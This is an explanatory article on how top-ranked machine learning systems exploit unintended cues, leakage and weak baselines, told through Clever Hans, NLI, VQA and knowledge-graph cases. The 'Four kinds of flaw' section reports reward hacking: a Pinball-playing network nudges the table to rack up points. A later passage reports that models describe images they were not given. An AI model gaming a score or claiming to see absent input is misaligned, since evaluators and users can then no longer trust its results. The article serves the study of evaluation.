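# Why flaws in top-ranked machine learning systems are found late, and who finds them

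## How a system can top a benchmark for the wrong reason

Machine learning researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. ImageNet, one of the best known, contains about a million photographs in a thousand classes. A system assigns each photograph to a class, and its score is the share it gets right. Machine learning systems learn from examples rather than from rules that a programmer writes, so most benchmarks have two parts. A system's makers fit it to the training set, for which they have the answers. They then score it on a held-out test set, which is kept out of training so that a system gains nothing by memorising the training examples. A public leaderboard ranks the scores. The benchmark winner is the system at the top, or the one that its makers present as the state of the art.

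Some systems have topped benchmarks by relying on an unintended cue, which is information that predicts the right answer on the benchmark but is not part of the ability being tested. Such cues have included a watermark in the corner of a photograph, a telltale word in a question, the look of images from one hospital's scanner, and an answer that somebody had left in a file. Relying on the cue still raises the score, so it may be a long time before anyone has a reason to look further.

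### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, was showing visitors a horse named Hans that answered questions by tapping a hoof. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), by the psychologist who solved the case, gives the fullest account. Von Osten had taught Hans for four years using elementary school methods, with a counting frame and numerals on cards. Hans appeared to add, multiply, read, work out dates and name musical notes. He also answered strangers when von Osten was away. This convinced many sceptics, because one of those strangers was a well-known zoologist with no obvious motive to help fake the answers.

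On 12 September thirteen people, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and Carl Stumpf, head of the university's psychological institute, signed a report on Hans. They had asked only whether the questioner was helping the horse on purpose. During the tests, members watched different parts of von Osten's body, while the circus manager, who knew the tricks of the trade, watched the whole man. Nobody saw a signal. They ruled out tricks and unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar", and called for a serious investigation. Much of the public took the report as confirmation that Hans could think.

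The commission's own minutes contain a hint to the contrary. In five tests, one man gave Hans a number and left. Von Osten, who did not know the number, then came in and asked Hans to calculate with it. Hans nearly always tapped the original number instead of the result. The commission noted a misunderstanding over the instructions as a possible excuse.

Pfungst, who worked under Stumpf, first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. He had number cards held up so that only the horse could see them, then repeated the test with a questioner who knew the number. Hans was right in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 tests when the questioner didn't. To test addition, two men each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that neither knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, and 29 when the experimenters repeated the same sums knowing the answers.

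Since the answer was coming from the people, the next tests varied whether the horse could see them. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not. Von Osten had at first supplied smaller blinders, and in 39 tests with those, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. He was right in 72% of them. Von Osten counted these as tests without sight and concluded that the horse needed no visual help, and newspapers printed reports to that effect.

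The signal was a movement of the questioner's head. After setting a problem, the questioner bent forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. The questioners did not know they were doing this. Pfungst learned to make the movements deliberately and could then get any answer he liked from Hans without asking a question. Stumpf published the result on 9 December, 88 days after the commission's report. Von Osten kept exhibiting the horse, and spectators who had been told exactly which movements to watch for still insisted there were none.

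Under ordinary conditions, a horse that could calculate and a horse that could read the questioner's head movements would both have scored in the high nineties. Adding spectators, questions and honest questioners would not have shown which ability the horse was using. Pfungst found out by keeping the task the same and removing one possible source of the answer.

### Why a held-out test set leaves the cue in place

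Photographs can contain unintended cues to the correct label, and the usual way of building a benchmark puts the same cues in both the training and test examples. *Evaluating machine accuracy on ImageNet* describes the common practice of drawing both sets from the same distribution, which in most cases means gathering one collection and splitting it.

The notation in Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, makes the consequence plain. Write $D$ for the process that produced the collection, $x$ for an example, $y$ for its right answer and $f$ for the system. The error that a researcher would like to know for that collection is the population loss, the chance that $f$ gets a fresh example from $D$ wrong:

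$$L_D(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,f(x)\neq y\,]$$

The researcher cannot compute this, and so counts mistakes on a test set $S$ of $n$ examples:

$$L_S(f)=\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{(x,y)\in S : f(x)\neq y\}$$

If nobody used $S$ in building $f$, then $L_S$ is a good estimate of $L_D$, and it improves as $n$ grows. With 10,000 test examples the 95% margin is at most about one percentage point either way. But a user wants to know the error on the material for which the system is meant. Call the source of that material $U$, and its error $L_U$. Then

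$$L_U-L_S=(L_D-L_S)+(L_U-L_D).$$

A held-out test set measures how well a system handles new examples from the collection it was trained on. Because every test example comes from that collection, the test can't measure how performance would change in the world outside it. A system that relies on an unintended cue in the collection can therefore score well even if the cue is unreliable elsewhere.

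Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. They are loosely based on the horse photographs in the image benchmark PASCAL VOC. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports that about a fifth of those photographs carried a source tag. Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures of horses, 200 of which carry a tag found on no other picture, and is split at random into equal halves. The test half then has 500 horses, about 100 of them tagged. Chance will shift that figure by a dozen or so, but practically never to zero. Three systems are scored by the share of horses they find, assuming for simplicity that none ever labels another picture as a horse. The first looks only for the tag. The second recognises 70% of horses by their appearance, tagged or not, and also labels every picture in which it detects the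 tag as a horse. The third ignores tags and recognises 74% of horses.

| System | All 500 test horses | The 400 untagged horses |
|---|---|---|
| Tag only | 100 (20%) | 0 (0%) |
| Appearance (70%) plus tag | 380 (76%) | 280 (70%) |
| Appearance (74%) alone | 370 (74%) | 296 (74%) |

The second system scores higher on the benchmark but is worse at recognising horses. The tag adds six points to its score, because 20% of the horses are tagged and the system would otherwise have missed 30% of those (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06). It loses those six points on pictures without the tag. A test set a thousand times larger, with the same share of tagged horses, would only measure the system's 76% score more precisely.

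A six-point gain also looks like an ordinary advance that a better design might bring, and the tag produces no strange errors to attract attention. A system that relied on the tag alone would look suspicious at 20%, but one that combines the tag with some real skill looks like an improvement.

### Overfitting by repeated use

Researchers have long worried about another way a test score can mislead, called adaptive overfitting. They try many versions of a system on the same test set and keep the one that scores best, so some of its lead is luck with those particular examples. This effect belongs in the first bracket, because $L_S$ drops below $L_D$ when the choice of $f$ depends on $S$. By the late 2010s, researchers had been reusing the test sets of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, for almost ten years, so it was reasonable to expect adaptive overfitting on both.

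Recht and colleagues checked by rebuilding both test sets. They used the original sources and labelling instructions to assemble 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Every model's accuracy fell on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the leading model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

The ranking, however, hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first, and AlexNet, the oldest neural network in the ImageNet comparison, was 64th on both sets. The ImageNet leader fell to third, but its new score matched the new leader's to one decimal place. Later models lost the least accuracy, with each point gained on the old test set corresponding to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. If years of tuning had made the old test sets unreliable, these models should have lost the most, because they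 had had the most opportunity to benefit. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against that common fear, though Recht and colleagues concede that it does not rule out a penalty that affects every model equally.

The researchers attributed the drop to the new pictures being slightly harder. For ImageNet, they had asked crowd workers whether each candidate picture showed the class in question, and they could vary how many workers had to agree. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points when the new pictures matched the old ones in agreement, fell by 3.2 points under a stricter rule, and rose by 2.1 points when they used only the pictures with the highest agreement. A good part of the drop may come from the matching procedure itself. About ten votes per picture give a noisy estimate of agreement, and a picture selected on lucky votes is probably less clear than its agreement rate suggests.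 The new pictures were also much less difficult for people than for models. *Evaluating machine accuracy on ImageNet* rescored the comparison with labels that allow several right answers per picture, and models still lost 5 to 8 points, while two of the human labellers lost less than one.

A second check, which needed no new data, used results from Kaggle, a platform where organisations post machine learning competitions. Kaggle randomly divides each test set into a public part, whose scores entrants see on the leaderboard during the contest, and a private part, whose scores stay hidden until the end and decide the winner. According to *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), the split is meant to guard against tuning to the leaderboard. It also creates a natural experiment, because entrants can adapt to the public part but hardly, if at all, to the private one. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine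 Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores across 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions and some with as many as 35,000.

Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting. In the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, the average gap was mostly within two points of zero and was negative about as often as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps, and all five had something wrong with the test data. One had a public test set of 90 examples, another had recordings from only seven people, and a third had a non-random split. The top tenth of entries in the most popular contests showed signs of mild overfitting, at around one point. The researchers suggest a minimum of 10,000 examples for a test set.

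Small differences in score can still change the order at the top of a leaderboard, where scores are close. Roelofs and colleagues left rank changes out of their analysis because noise alone will reorder near-equal entries. Results from other competitions indicate roughly how much rankings can change.

- In a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, with close to 2,000 participants, the leader on the public board finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) attributes the fall to overfitting, since the team said that it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score.
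- On the document-search benchmark *MS MARCO* (2021) the top public entry came out third or fourth in expectation, depending on the metric, on a private set of 45 queries. With so few queries much of that could be noise.
- *MLE-bench* (2024), which has AI agents enter old Kaggle contests, grades them against the private board because its makers found that human entries sometimes overfit the public one.

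Reusing a test set has a small effect on scores and occasionally makes a system lose first place, but it does not explain how a system could lead a benchmark for years without having the ability in question. The reassuring results also don't show whether systems rely on cues. Kaggle shuffles the public and private parts together before splitting them, so a tag on a fifth of the horse images will appear on about a fifth in each part, and a system that exploits it will get matching scores on both. A new test set built faithfully from the same source might well contain the tag too. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that differences between data sources are a more pressing problem than reuse.

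### Four kinds of flaw

Cues in the data are one of four reasons a winning score can fail to reflect the ability it is supposed to measure. Each requires a different check, and people who find one often describe it in terms meant for another.

A cue in the data is a pattern that the collectors introduced without noticing. Besides the horse tag, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the borders of the picture. The network accepts only square inputs, so the experimenters had padded the edges of the photographs, and the padding around aeroplanes came out a uniform blue. When they changed the padding method, the network's output changed.

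Leakage means that information about the correct answers reaches the system through the data or the test setup. For example, one scan of a patient may be in the training set and another scan of the same patient in the test set. Contamination is the form of leakage that matters most for language models, whose training text may include the benchmark's questions and answers. Clever Hans is also a case of leakage, because the person who posed the problem was giving away the answer.

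Reward hacking takes place during the test, when a model earns the score without doing the task as intended. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a network that played the Atari game Pinball better than people do. It hardly used the flippers. Instead, it moved the ball next to a high-scoring switch and repeatedly nudged the virtual table so that the ball kept rolling across the switch, scoring points indefinitely. A real pinball machine would have registered a tilt, but the game's software allowed the nudging. The flaw was in the scoring rule and didn't depend on misleading examples in a data set.

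An entrant can top a benchmark by rigging it. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) lists two motives for deliberately attacking a public leaderboard. The entrant may want an inflated score to discourage rivals from making a final submission, or may want to work out the hidden answers from the scores and use them as extra training data.

Only rigging involves intent by the submitter. In the other three, the people who present the result usually believe it and may be the last to suspect a problem. The commission of September 1904 looked for rigging and correctly found none. Investigators who check only for dishonesty will clear most flawed top-ranked systems, because most of the people who make them are honest.

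It is not always clear what counts as rigging. The word seems too strong for the Higgs team that tuned its entry to the public leaderboard, because the team said so openly and the private leaderboard made the tactic worthless. Doing the same thing in secret, on a benchmark with no private part, would be rigging.

### When a cue is a fair regularity

A system can sometimes have good reason to use more than the object itself. When Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the ways in which one classifier recognised horses, they found that it relied on the animal and its rider in some pictures, on the source tag in others, and on wooden hurdles and similar surroundings of horse riding in others. Horses jump over hurdles outside the collection too, and a person who glimpsed a brown blur above a striped pole would also guess that it was a horse.

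The hurdle and the tag differ partly in where they reliably indicate a horse. The tag is a by-product of where some photographs came from, and it will be missing from nearly every picture the system is given later. Hurdles will usually still appear with horses, though they will sometimes mislead the system, when the course is empty. In the notation above, a cue does damage to the extent that it makes $L_U$ larger than $L_D$, which can be measured by testing on pictures from elsewhere.

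Whether a cue holds up in use cannot be the whole criterion, because some reliable cues still defeat the purpose. The claim that people attach to the score also matters. If they claim that a program sorts holiday photographs, it can fairly use a hurdle to identify a horse or blue sky to identify an aeroplane. Neither cue is acceptable, however reliable, if they claim that the program recognises the shapes of horses and aeroplanes. Hans's performances likewise demonstrated an ability to perceive minute movements, which Stumpf called astounding, but not an ability to do arithmetic.

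In Breakout, another Atari game, a network learned to dig a tunnel at the edge of the wall and send the ball through it. Human players do this too, and Lapuschkin and colleagues count it as strategy, but they say people would call the nudging in Pinball cheating. Both networks maximised the score under the rules as programmed, so the distinction depends on what observers think the game is for.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart made this point in 1992, in a passage that *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reprints. When a network generalises in a way that surprises its makers, they wrote, one could as well say that it had been using "a different definition" of the category all along. They are right as far as the training examples go. If every tagged picture shows a horse, no example in the collection counts against using the tag to identify horses, so a learning procedure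 that does this has made no error. People make the error when they interpret the score, and they can avoid it only by deciding which information should count before they see which system won.

### The network that detected tanks by the weather

The Dreyfus brothers illustrated their point with a story that has become the standard warning about unintended cues. In their account, the army wanted a neural network to find tanks half hidden among trees. Researchers photographed a wood with and without tanks, trained the network on some of the pictures, and found that it also correctly sorted the pictures they had kept back. To confirm the result, they took more photographs in the same wood, and the network failed completely. Somebody eventually noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognize the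 weather rather than the tanks.

The tank story is a very good illustration because the held-out pictures come from the same two days as the training pictures, so the network passes the test and the cue stays hidden until someone collects new data. But it is very weak evidence, because nobody has found the experiment. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* gathers versions from several decades, and they differ on nearly every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and the pictures are taken from the ground, the air or a satellite. The cue is cloud, shadow, time of day or how the film was developed. In some versions the researchers see their mistake within hours, in others only after an embarrassing demonstration to the military. In some, the network even fails on the held-out pictures, which would point to a different fault. Any citations lead to other retellings. *Detecting Tanks*,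 a separate search for the source, got back to the same 1992 text, in which the Dreyfus brothers themselves call the story a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus retold it in a book that same year without using that word.

In the early 1960s Laveen Kanal and a colleague, N. C. Randall, did build a layered network to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports. An earlier study from the same project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images, so the network may not have been able to make the famous mistake. The other evidence is a 2013 email from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who remembered attending a talk about such a network some fifty years before. He recalled remarking from the audience that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the other on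 a cloudy one, but he did not say that anyone had looked into it.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that Fredkin's remark is the probable origin, and that people turned it from a question into a claim as they retold it. This is plausible, but it is also a conjecture, because Fredkin did not name the speaker, and only the date and the subject connect the speaker with Kanal and Randall. The essay also argues that the story exaggerates a real but fairly uncommon problem, and that people who want to warn about the problem should use real cases.

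Fredkin's objection was good and easy to test. Someone could have evened out the brightness of the photographs and run the network again, just as Pfungst tested the horse with blinders on. Nobody seems to have done this, and thirty years later the objection appeared in print as if it were a finding.

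## Baselines that expose a cue by leaving out part of the question

Pfungst removed the cue by hiding the questioner, and kept the sums. Machine learning researchers more often leave any cue in place and remove a part of the question that should be needed to answer it, then measure how well a model does anyway. A model tested this way is called a partial-input baseline. On a benchmark of questions about photographs, for example, the baseline is given the questions without the photographs. If it does better than guessing, something in the rest of the question is giving the answer away.

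### What the method can prove

1. Decide which part of the input the task requires.
2. Delete that part from every training and test example, and keep the right answers.
3. Train a model on what remains. A simple one will often do.
4. Compare its test score with chance and with the benchmark winner. Chance here usually means the score for always giving the most common answer.

A baseline score clearly above chance proves that the remaining input contains a cue, but not that the winner uses it. Suppose chance is 33%, the baseline gets 67% and the winner gets 87%. The winner may rely on the cue wherever it works, with real skill adding only the last 20 points, or it may not use the cue at all and get all 87 points through skill. Telling these apart requires testing the winner on questions where the cue is missing or points to a wrong answer. A system that relies on the cue will do much worse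 on them. The usual objection to such a test is that the new questions may also be harder in some other way.

A baseline that scores at chance doesn't rule out a cue. The model may be too simple to pick it up, or the cue may depend on two parts of the question together, so a model given only one of them can't detect it.

### Questions about pictures, without the pictures

In visual question answering, a system gets a photograph and a question about it, such as "How many zebras?". *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known benchmark, with about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions. *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, 2016), by three of the benchmark's creators, tested leading systems on 263 questions that were each asked about at least 25 different images. On 40% of these questions, the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge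 gave the same answer for at least half the images. An older system did so on 56%.

Giving the same answer for different images can be correct. Crowd workers wrote the questions while looking at the photographs, so they asked "What covers the ground?" only when snow covered it. The winning system was right 73% of the time on questions where it gave the same answer for just over half the images, compared with 60% overall. Agrawal and colleagues accept that this behaviour is in a sense correct, given the systems' training data.

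In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues, including Batra and Parikh, (2016) measured how well answers could be predicted from the questions alone. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. A model given only the questions scored 48% overall, compared with 27% for always answering "yes".

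They then repaired the benchmark by pairing images. For each question, a worker looked at 24 photographs similar to the original and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph. A model that isn't given the images has to give the same answer for both, so it gets at least one wrong.

| Accuracy (%) | Original training and test data | Original training data, balanced test | Balanced training and test data |
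|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.4 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| Question only | 48.2 | 41.4 | 43.0 |
| 2016 challenge winner | 60.4 | 54.2 | 59.1 |

In the middle column, the winner lost 6 points on the balanced images, about as many as the model that saw no images, which suggests that it had been using the same cue. Some of the loss may have another cause, because the paired photographs are very alike and a system has to notice finer differences between them. The recovery in the last column is partly due to more data, since the balanced training set is about twice as large as the original. The winner reached 56.1% when it was trained on a balanced set the size of the original.

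The repair worked in part. Workers could find no suitable second photograph for 22% of the questions, for instance when they needed a banana that wasn't yellow. For about 9%, the second photograph turned out to have the same answer. Part of the question-only score of 43% would be expected even with perfect pairing, because the wording of a question legitimately narrows down the answers and a model that never sees the pictures can still be right about one in each pair.

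### Story endings without the story

The Story Cloze Test gives a system the first four sentences of a short story and two possible endings, one sensible and one not. Its makers guarded against cues by having the same crowd worker write both endings in a pair, so that differences between writers couldn't give the answer away, and by trying nine baselines, all of which scored near chance. A year after the release, the best published score had just passed 60%, while people scored 100%.

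*The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that the team had entered in a competition on the test. It ignored the stories and used only the style of the endings: their length, short runs of words, and groups of four characters. It chose correctly 72.4% of the time, 2.3 points below the best system of the day. This was possible because the workers wrote differently when they had to produce a wrong ending. Their wrong endings were slightly shorter (8.47 words against 8.75), had fewer pronouns and exclamation marks, and used more negative words such as "hates". Each difference is small, but a classifier can combine many of them.

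The nine earlier baselines probably missed this because the official training stories have only proper endings, so a model trained on them has no bad endings to learn from. Schwartz and colleagues trained their model on the development set, a smaller collection meant for tuning, which has both proper and bad endings.

Schwartz and colleagues deliberately built the cue into the next leading system, so no further test was needed to show that the system used it. They combined their style features with a language model that read the whole story, which raised the model's score from 67.7% to 75.2%, a new record on a test of story understanding. To repair such a benchmark, somebody would have to collect new endings under different instructions, because deleting particular words would not fix it. Schwartz and colleagues advised the makers of future benchmarks to take more care over what they ask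 writers to do.

### Inference from one sentence out of two

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. The possible answers are entailment (the hypothesis must be true), contradiction and neutral. Crowd workers for SNLI, a benchmark of about 550,000 such pairs, were shown the caption of a photograph and asked to write one hypothesis for each answer.

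Two teams tested classifiers on natural language inference datasets using only the hypothesis, without the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used an off-the-shelf text classifier whose only input features were single words and pairs of adjacent words. It scored 67% on SNLI, where always giving the most common answer scores 34%. Samuel Bowman, a member of the team, had led the creation of SNLI. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reached 69% on SNLI with a neural network and ran the same test on nine other datasets. Using the hypothesis alone beat always giving the most common answer on six of the ten datasets. On one of them it also beat the best published system, by 86.6% to 80.6%. Poliak and colleagues credit a student's course project with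 finding the SNLI flaw independently.

The cue came from the workers' shortcuts. To contradict a caption, they often added a word like "nobody" or "no". For a neutral sentence they added a purpose, and for an entailed one they made the caption vaguer. The instructions may have encouraged these shortcuts. Their worked example was a caption about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailment and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the neutral sentence. "Animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of entailment. The word "cat" became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs.

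Gururangan and colleagues then tested three high-performing systems for reliance on the cue. They divided the test set into easy questions, which their hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of the three systems scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such systems rely heavily on the cue. The gap supports this, but a system that did exactly what the classifier did would score zero on the hard questions, so this one had learned a good deal more. Some hard questions are no doubt hard for other reasons, so the 21-point gap is only a rough measure of how much the cue helped.

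Gururangan and colleagues explain that deleting the easy questions does not fix the dataset, because it creates new cues. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains mainly in neutral and entailed sentences and becomes a cue for those answers. They recommended balancing the cues across the answers, and released the hard questions as an additional test set. People who still train on such data can also try to repair the model. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, a 2026 paper, uses a hypothesis-only network to reduce what the main model learns from the cues.

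### A cue that needs both sentences

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected a cue that no hypothesis-only model could find. In the training data of MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with more varied text, a hypothesis that uses only words from its premise usually follows from that premise; 2,158 pairs fit this pattern and 261 break it. A system could do well by answering "entailment" whenever all the words in the hypothesis also appear in the premise.

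"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested whether systems trained on MultiNLI assume that a premise entails any hypothesis that reuses its words. Its test set, HANS, contains 30,000 generated pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, and the assumption is wrong for half of them. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". The four systems tested included BERT, a Google language model that was the state of the art on MultiNLI. All four were nearly always right when the premise entailed the hypothesis. When it didn't, most of their scores were below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. BERT got none of the pairs right in which the subject and object had changed places.

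The pairs were also harder for people than ordinary MultiNLI questions, and crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy. But the workers were about equally accurate on both halves (75% and 77%), so difficulty alone doesn't explain why the systems failed on only one half.

McCoy and colleagues next added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, making it about 8% larger. BERT and most of the other models then did very well on HANS. BERT's score on MultiNLI only rose from 84.1% to 84.4%, so the benchmark could hardly distinguish a model with the flaw from one that had largely lost it.

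This repair also had limits. In another experiment, the team left some sentence types out of the added data. BERT handled some of the omitted types, but when the added data included passive sentences only as non-entailments, the model got every passive entailment wrong. It had probably learned a new cue, that a passive premise never implies anything.

### Argument comprehension and the word "not"

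Another benchmark tests whether a system can follow an argument. One item has the claim "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason "People can choose not to use Google". The system has to choose between two missing steps, or warrants: that other search engines don't redirect to Google, or that they all do. Only the first makes the reason support the claim. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the benchmark, concluded that the task could not be solved just by looking at which words occur, partly because a language model that compared the wording of the warrants had scored at about chance on the test set.

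Niven and Kao, who had worked on the task before, tested BERT on it in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019). Its best run out of 20 scored 77%, three points below the average for untrained people. They doubted the result because BERT had no obvious source for the knowledge about monopolies and search engines that the arguments require. They then trained it on the warrants alone, without the claims or reasons, and its best run still reached 71%.

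The strongest single cue they found was the word "not". They describe a cue with two numbers. Its coverage $\xi$ is the share of items in which exactly one of the two warrants contains the word. Its productivity $\pi$ is the share of those items in which the warrant with the word is the right one. Someone who picks the warrant with "not" whenever possible, and otherwise tosses a coin, can expect an accuracy of

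$$A=\xi\pi+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\xi).$$

Across the whole dataset $\xi$ is 0.64 and $\pi$ is 0.61, so $A = 0.39 + 0.18 = 0.57$. On the test set "not" is more common but much less reliable ($\xi = 0.77$, $\pi = 0.52$), and the formula gives under 52%. Looking for "not" therefore adds less than two points over chance there, but BERT gained 21 points over chance from the warrants, so it must have combined many weaker cues. Niven and Kao found that BERT relied on "not" less than simpler models did.

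They also argue that cues account for all of the 77%: 71 points from the warrants, four more when BERT is also given the reason, and two more when it is given the claim instead. This sum is weak evidence, because each score is the best of 20 runs and the gains need not add up. Their repaired test is much better evidence. For every item, they added a copy with the same two warrants but the claim negated, so that the wrong warrant became the right one. A rule that uses only the warrants picks the same one both times and is right exactly once, so it scores 50%. BERT, trained on the original data, averaged 50% on the repaired test, with a best run of 53%.

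The copies don't remove every cue. When Niven and Kao also trained on negated examples, scores rose above chance again, which they attributed to patterns linking words in the claim to words in the warrant. As with HANS, a fix to one part of the input doesn't remove a cue that depends on two parts.

### When a trivial method matches the leaders

A related check keeps the whole question but replaces the sophisticated system with a trivial one. If the trivial system does as well, then either the benchmark is easier or the sophisticated system is worse than people thought.

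Knowledge graphs store facts as triples, such as (Honolulu, city of, United States). The benchmark FB15k hides some triples from a graph of about 15,000 entities, and a system has to rank all the entities as candidates for the missing end of each. The usual score is the mean reciprocal rank. If the right entity comes in at position $r_i$ for question $i$, then over $N$ questions

$$\text{MRR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i},$$

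so that always ranking it first gives 1 and always ranking it second gives 0.5.

In 2015 Toutanova and Chen, in *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference*, noticed that for 81% of the test triples in FB15k, the training data contained a direct link between the same two entities. Often it was the same fact in reverse, such as an award listing its nominee and the nominee listing the award. (*Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2020) counts only exact reversals and gets 70%.) A simple model that used only direct links scored 0.78, while the best learned system in their comparison scored 0.56. Toutanova and Chen built a replacement, FB15k-237, by keeping only one of each set of duplicate or inverse relations and removing test triples whose entities had a direct link in training. The link model's score fell to 0.06.

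Others kept using the old version. In *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017) name four papers that did, and suggest the reason was that nobody had shown how serious the problem was. They wrote a program that finds pairs of mirror-image relations in the training data, answers test questions by reversing known facts, and guesses when it finds no fact to reverse. They ran it on FB15k, on WN18 (a similar benchmark built from a dictionary), and on repaired versions of both.

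| Mean reciprocal rank | FB15k | FB15k-237 (repaired) | WN18 | WN18RR (repaired) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal rule | 0.660 | 0.010 | 0.963 | 0.35 |
| DistMult | 0.654 | 0.241 | 0.822 | 0.43 |
| ComplEx | 0.692 | 0.247 | 0.941 | 0.44 |
| R-GCN | 0.696 | 0.248 | 0.814 | not reported |
| ConvE | 0.657 | 0.325 | 0.943 | 0.43 |

The abstract describes the rule as state of the art on both original benchmarks. A reader later found an error in the program, and after the team corrected it, the claim holds on this measure for WN18 but not for FB15k, where a system called ANALOGY scored 0.725. The rule still matches respectable learned systems on FB15k, which is still a serious problem. Removing the leak also changed the order of those systems. ConvE trailed R-GCN on FB15k but clearly beat it on the repaired version. Dettmers and colleagues built ConvE, so they stood to gain from the switch, but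 the case for it doesn't depend on their motives.

The reversal rule does poorly on FB15k-237, but on WN18RR it still gets about four fifths of the top model's score. This is because the repair that produced WN18RR left in symmetric relations such as "similar to", where a fact and its reverse look the same.

Recommender systems suggest items such as films or products. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) collected 18 neural network methods for this task from leading conferences and were able to reproduce seven. They compared these with carefully tuned simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked. Six of the seven did not consistently beat the simple methods. The seventh did, but it did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method. In a longer study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender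 Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 neural methods.

Most of these cases involve no cue. Recommending what similar people liked works well, and the new methods had looked better because their developers compared them with weak or badly tuned baselines. A few cases were worse. Two teams had used test scores to decide when to stop training. Another method, SpectralCF, beat every simple method by a wide margin on its developers' published training and test split. On random splits made as its paper described, it did slightly worse, at the cutoff the paper emphasized, than recommending the most popular films to everybody. The published test set heavily over-represented popular films, and the developers gave no explanation when asked.

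Someone has to tune the simple methods for every new paper, because a new dataset can't fix a weak comparison. The work is dull, and language models may now be able to do it. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026), a language model builds the baselines from a paper's materials. Their strength seems to depend far more on the training data than on the paper's text. Across nine tasks, withholding the text lowered the median strength from 0.88 to between 0.82 and 0.83 on the study's scale, while withholding the training data lowered it to 0.17.

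### The same checks on current models

The 2018 baselines learned nearly everything about a task from the benchmark's own examples, so a high score had to come from cues in those examples. A large language model has already learned a great deal from other data, so it may correctly answer a question about a picture it wasn't given because the wording gives the answer away, because its training covered the subject, or because the question itself was in its training data.

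Models score high on multimodal benchmarks, which test them on images and text together, even when the images are removed. *MIRAGE* (2026) divides a model's accuracy without the images by its accuracy with them. The ratio was above one half for every frontier model and benchmark tested, and the models often described the missing image as though they could see it. The ratio is not corrected for guessing, so a model that gets 80% with images and guesses among four options without them would have a ratio of 0.31 even on a benchmark with no cues.

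*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes a way to separate cues from knowledge. Before release, the makers of a benchmark train a blind model, which sees only the text, on some of the test questions and score it on the others. Any improvement over the same model without this training comes from patterns that the questions share. On VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding of videos, this training added 18 points to the blind score. On MMMU, a collection of university-level questions with images, it added little, even though GPT-4o could already answer 52% of the multiple-choice questions blind. MMMU's problem therefore seems to be mostly that a knowledgeable reader can answer questions without the picture. Removing the most predictable questions from VSI-Bench cut a trained model's blind score from 44.7% to 32.0%, but on MMMU this worked no better than removing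 questions at random.

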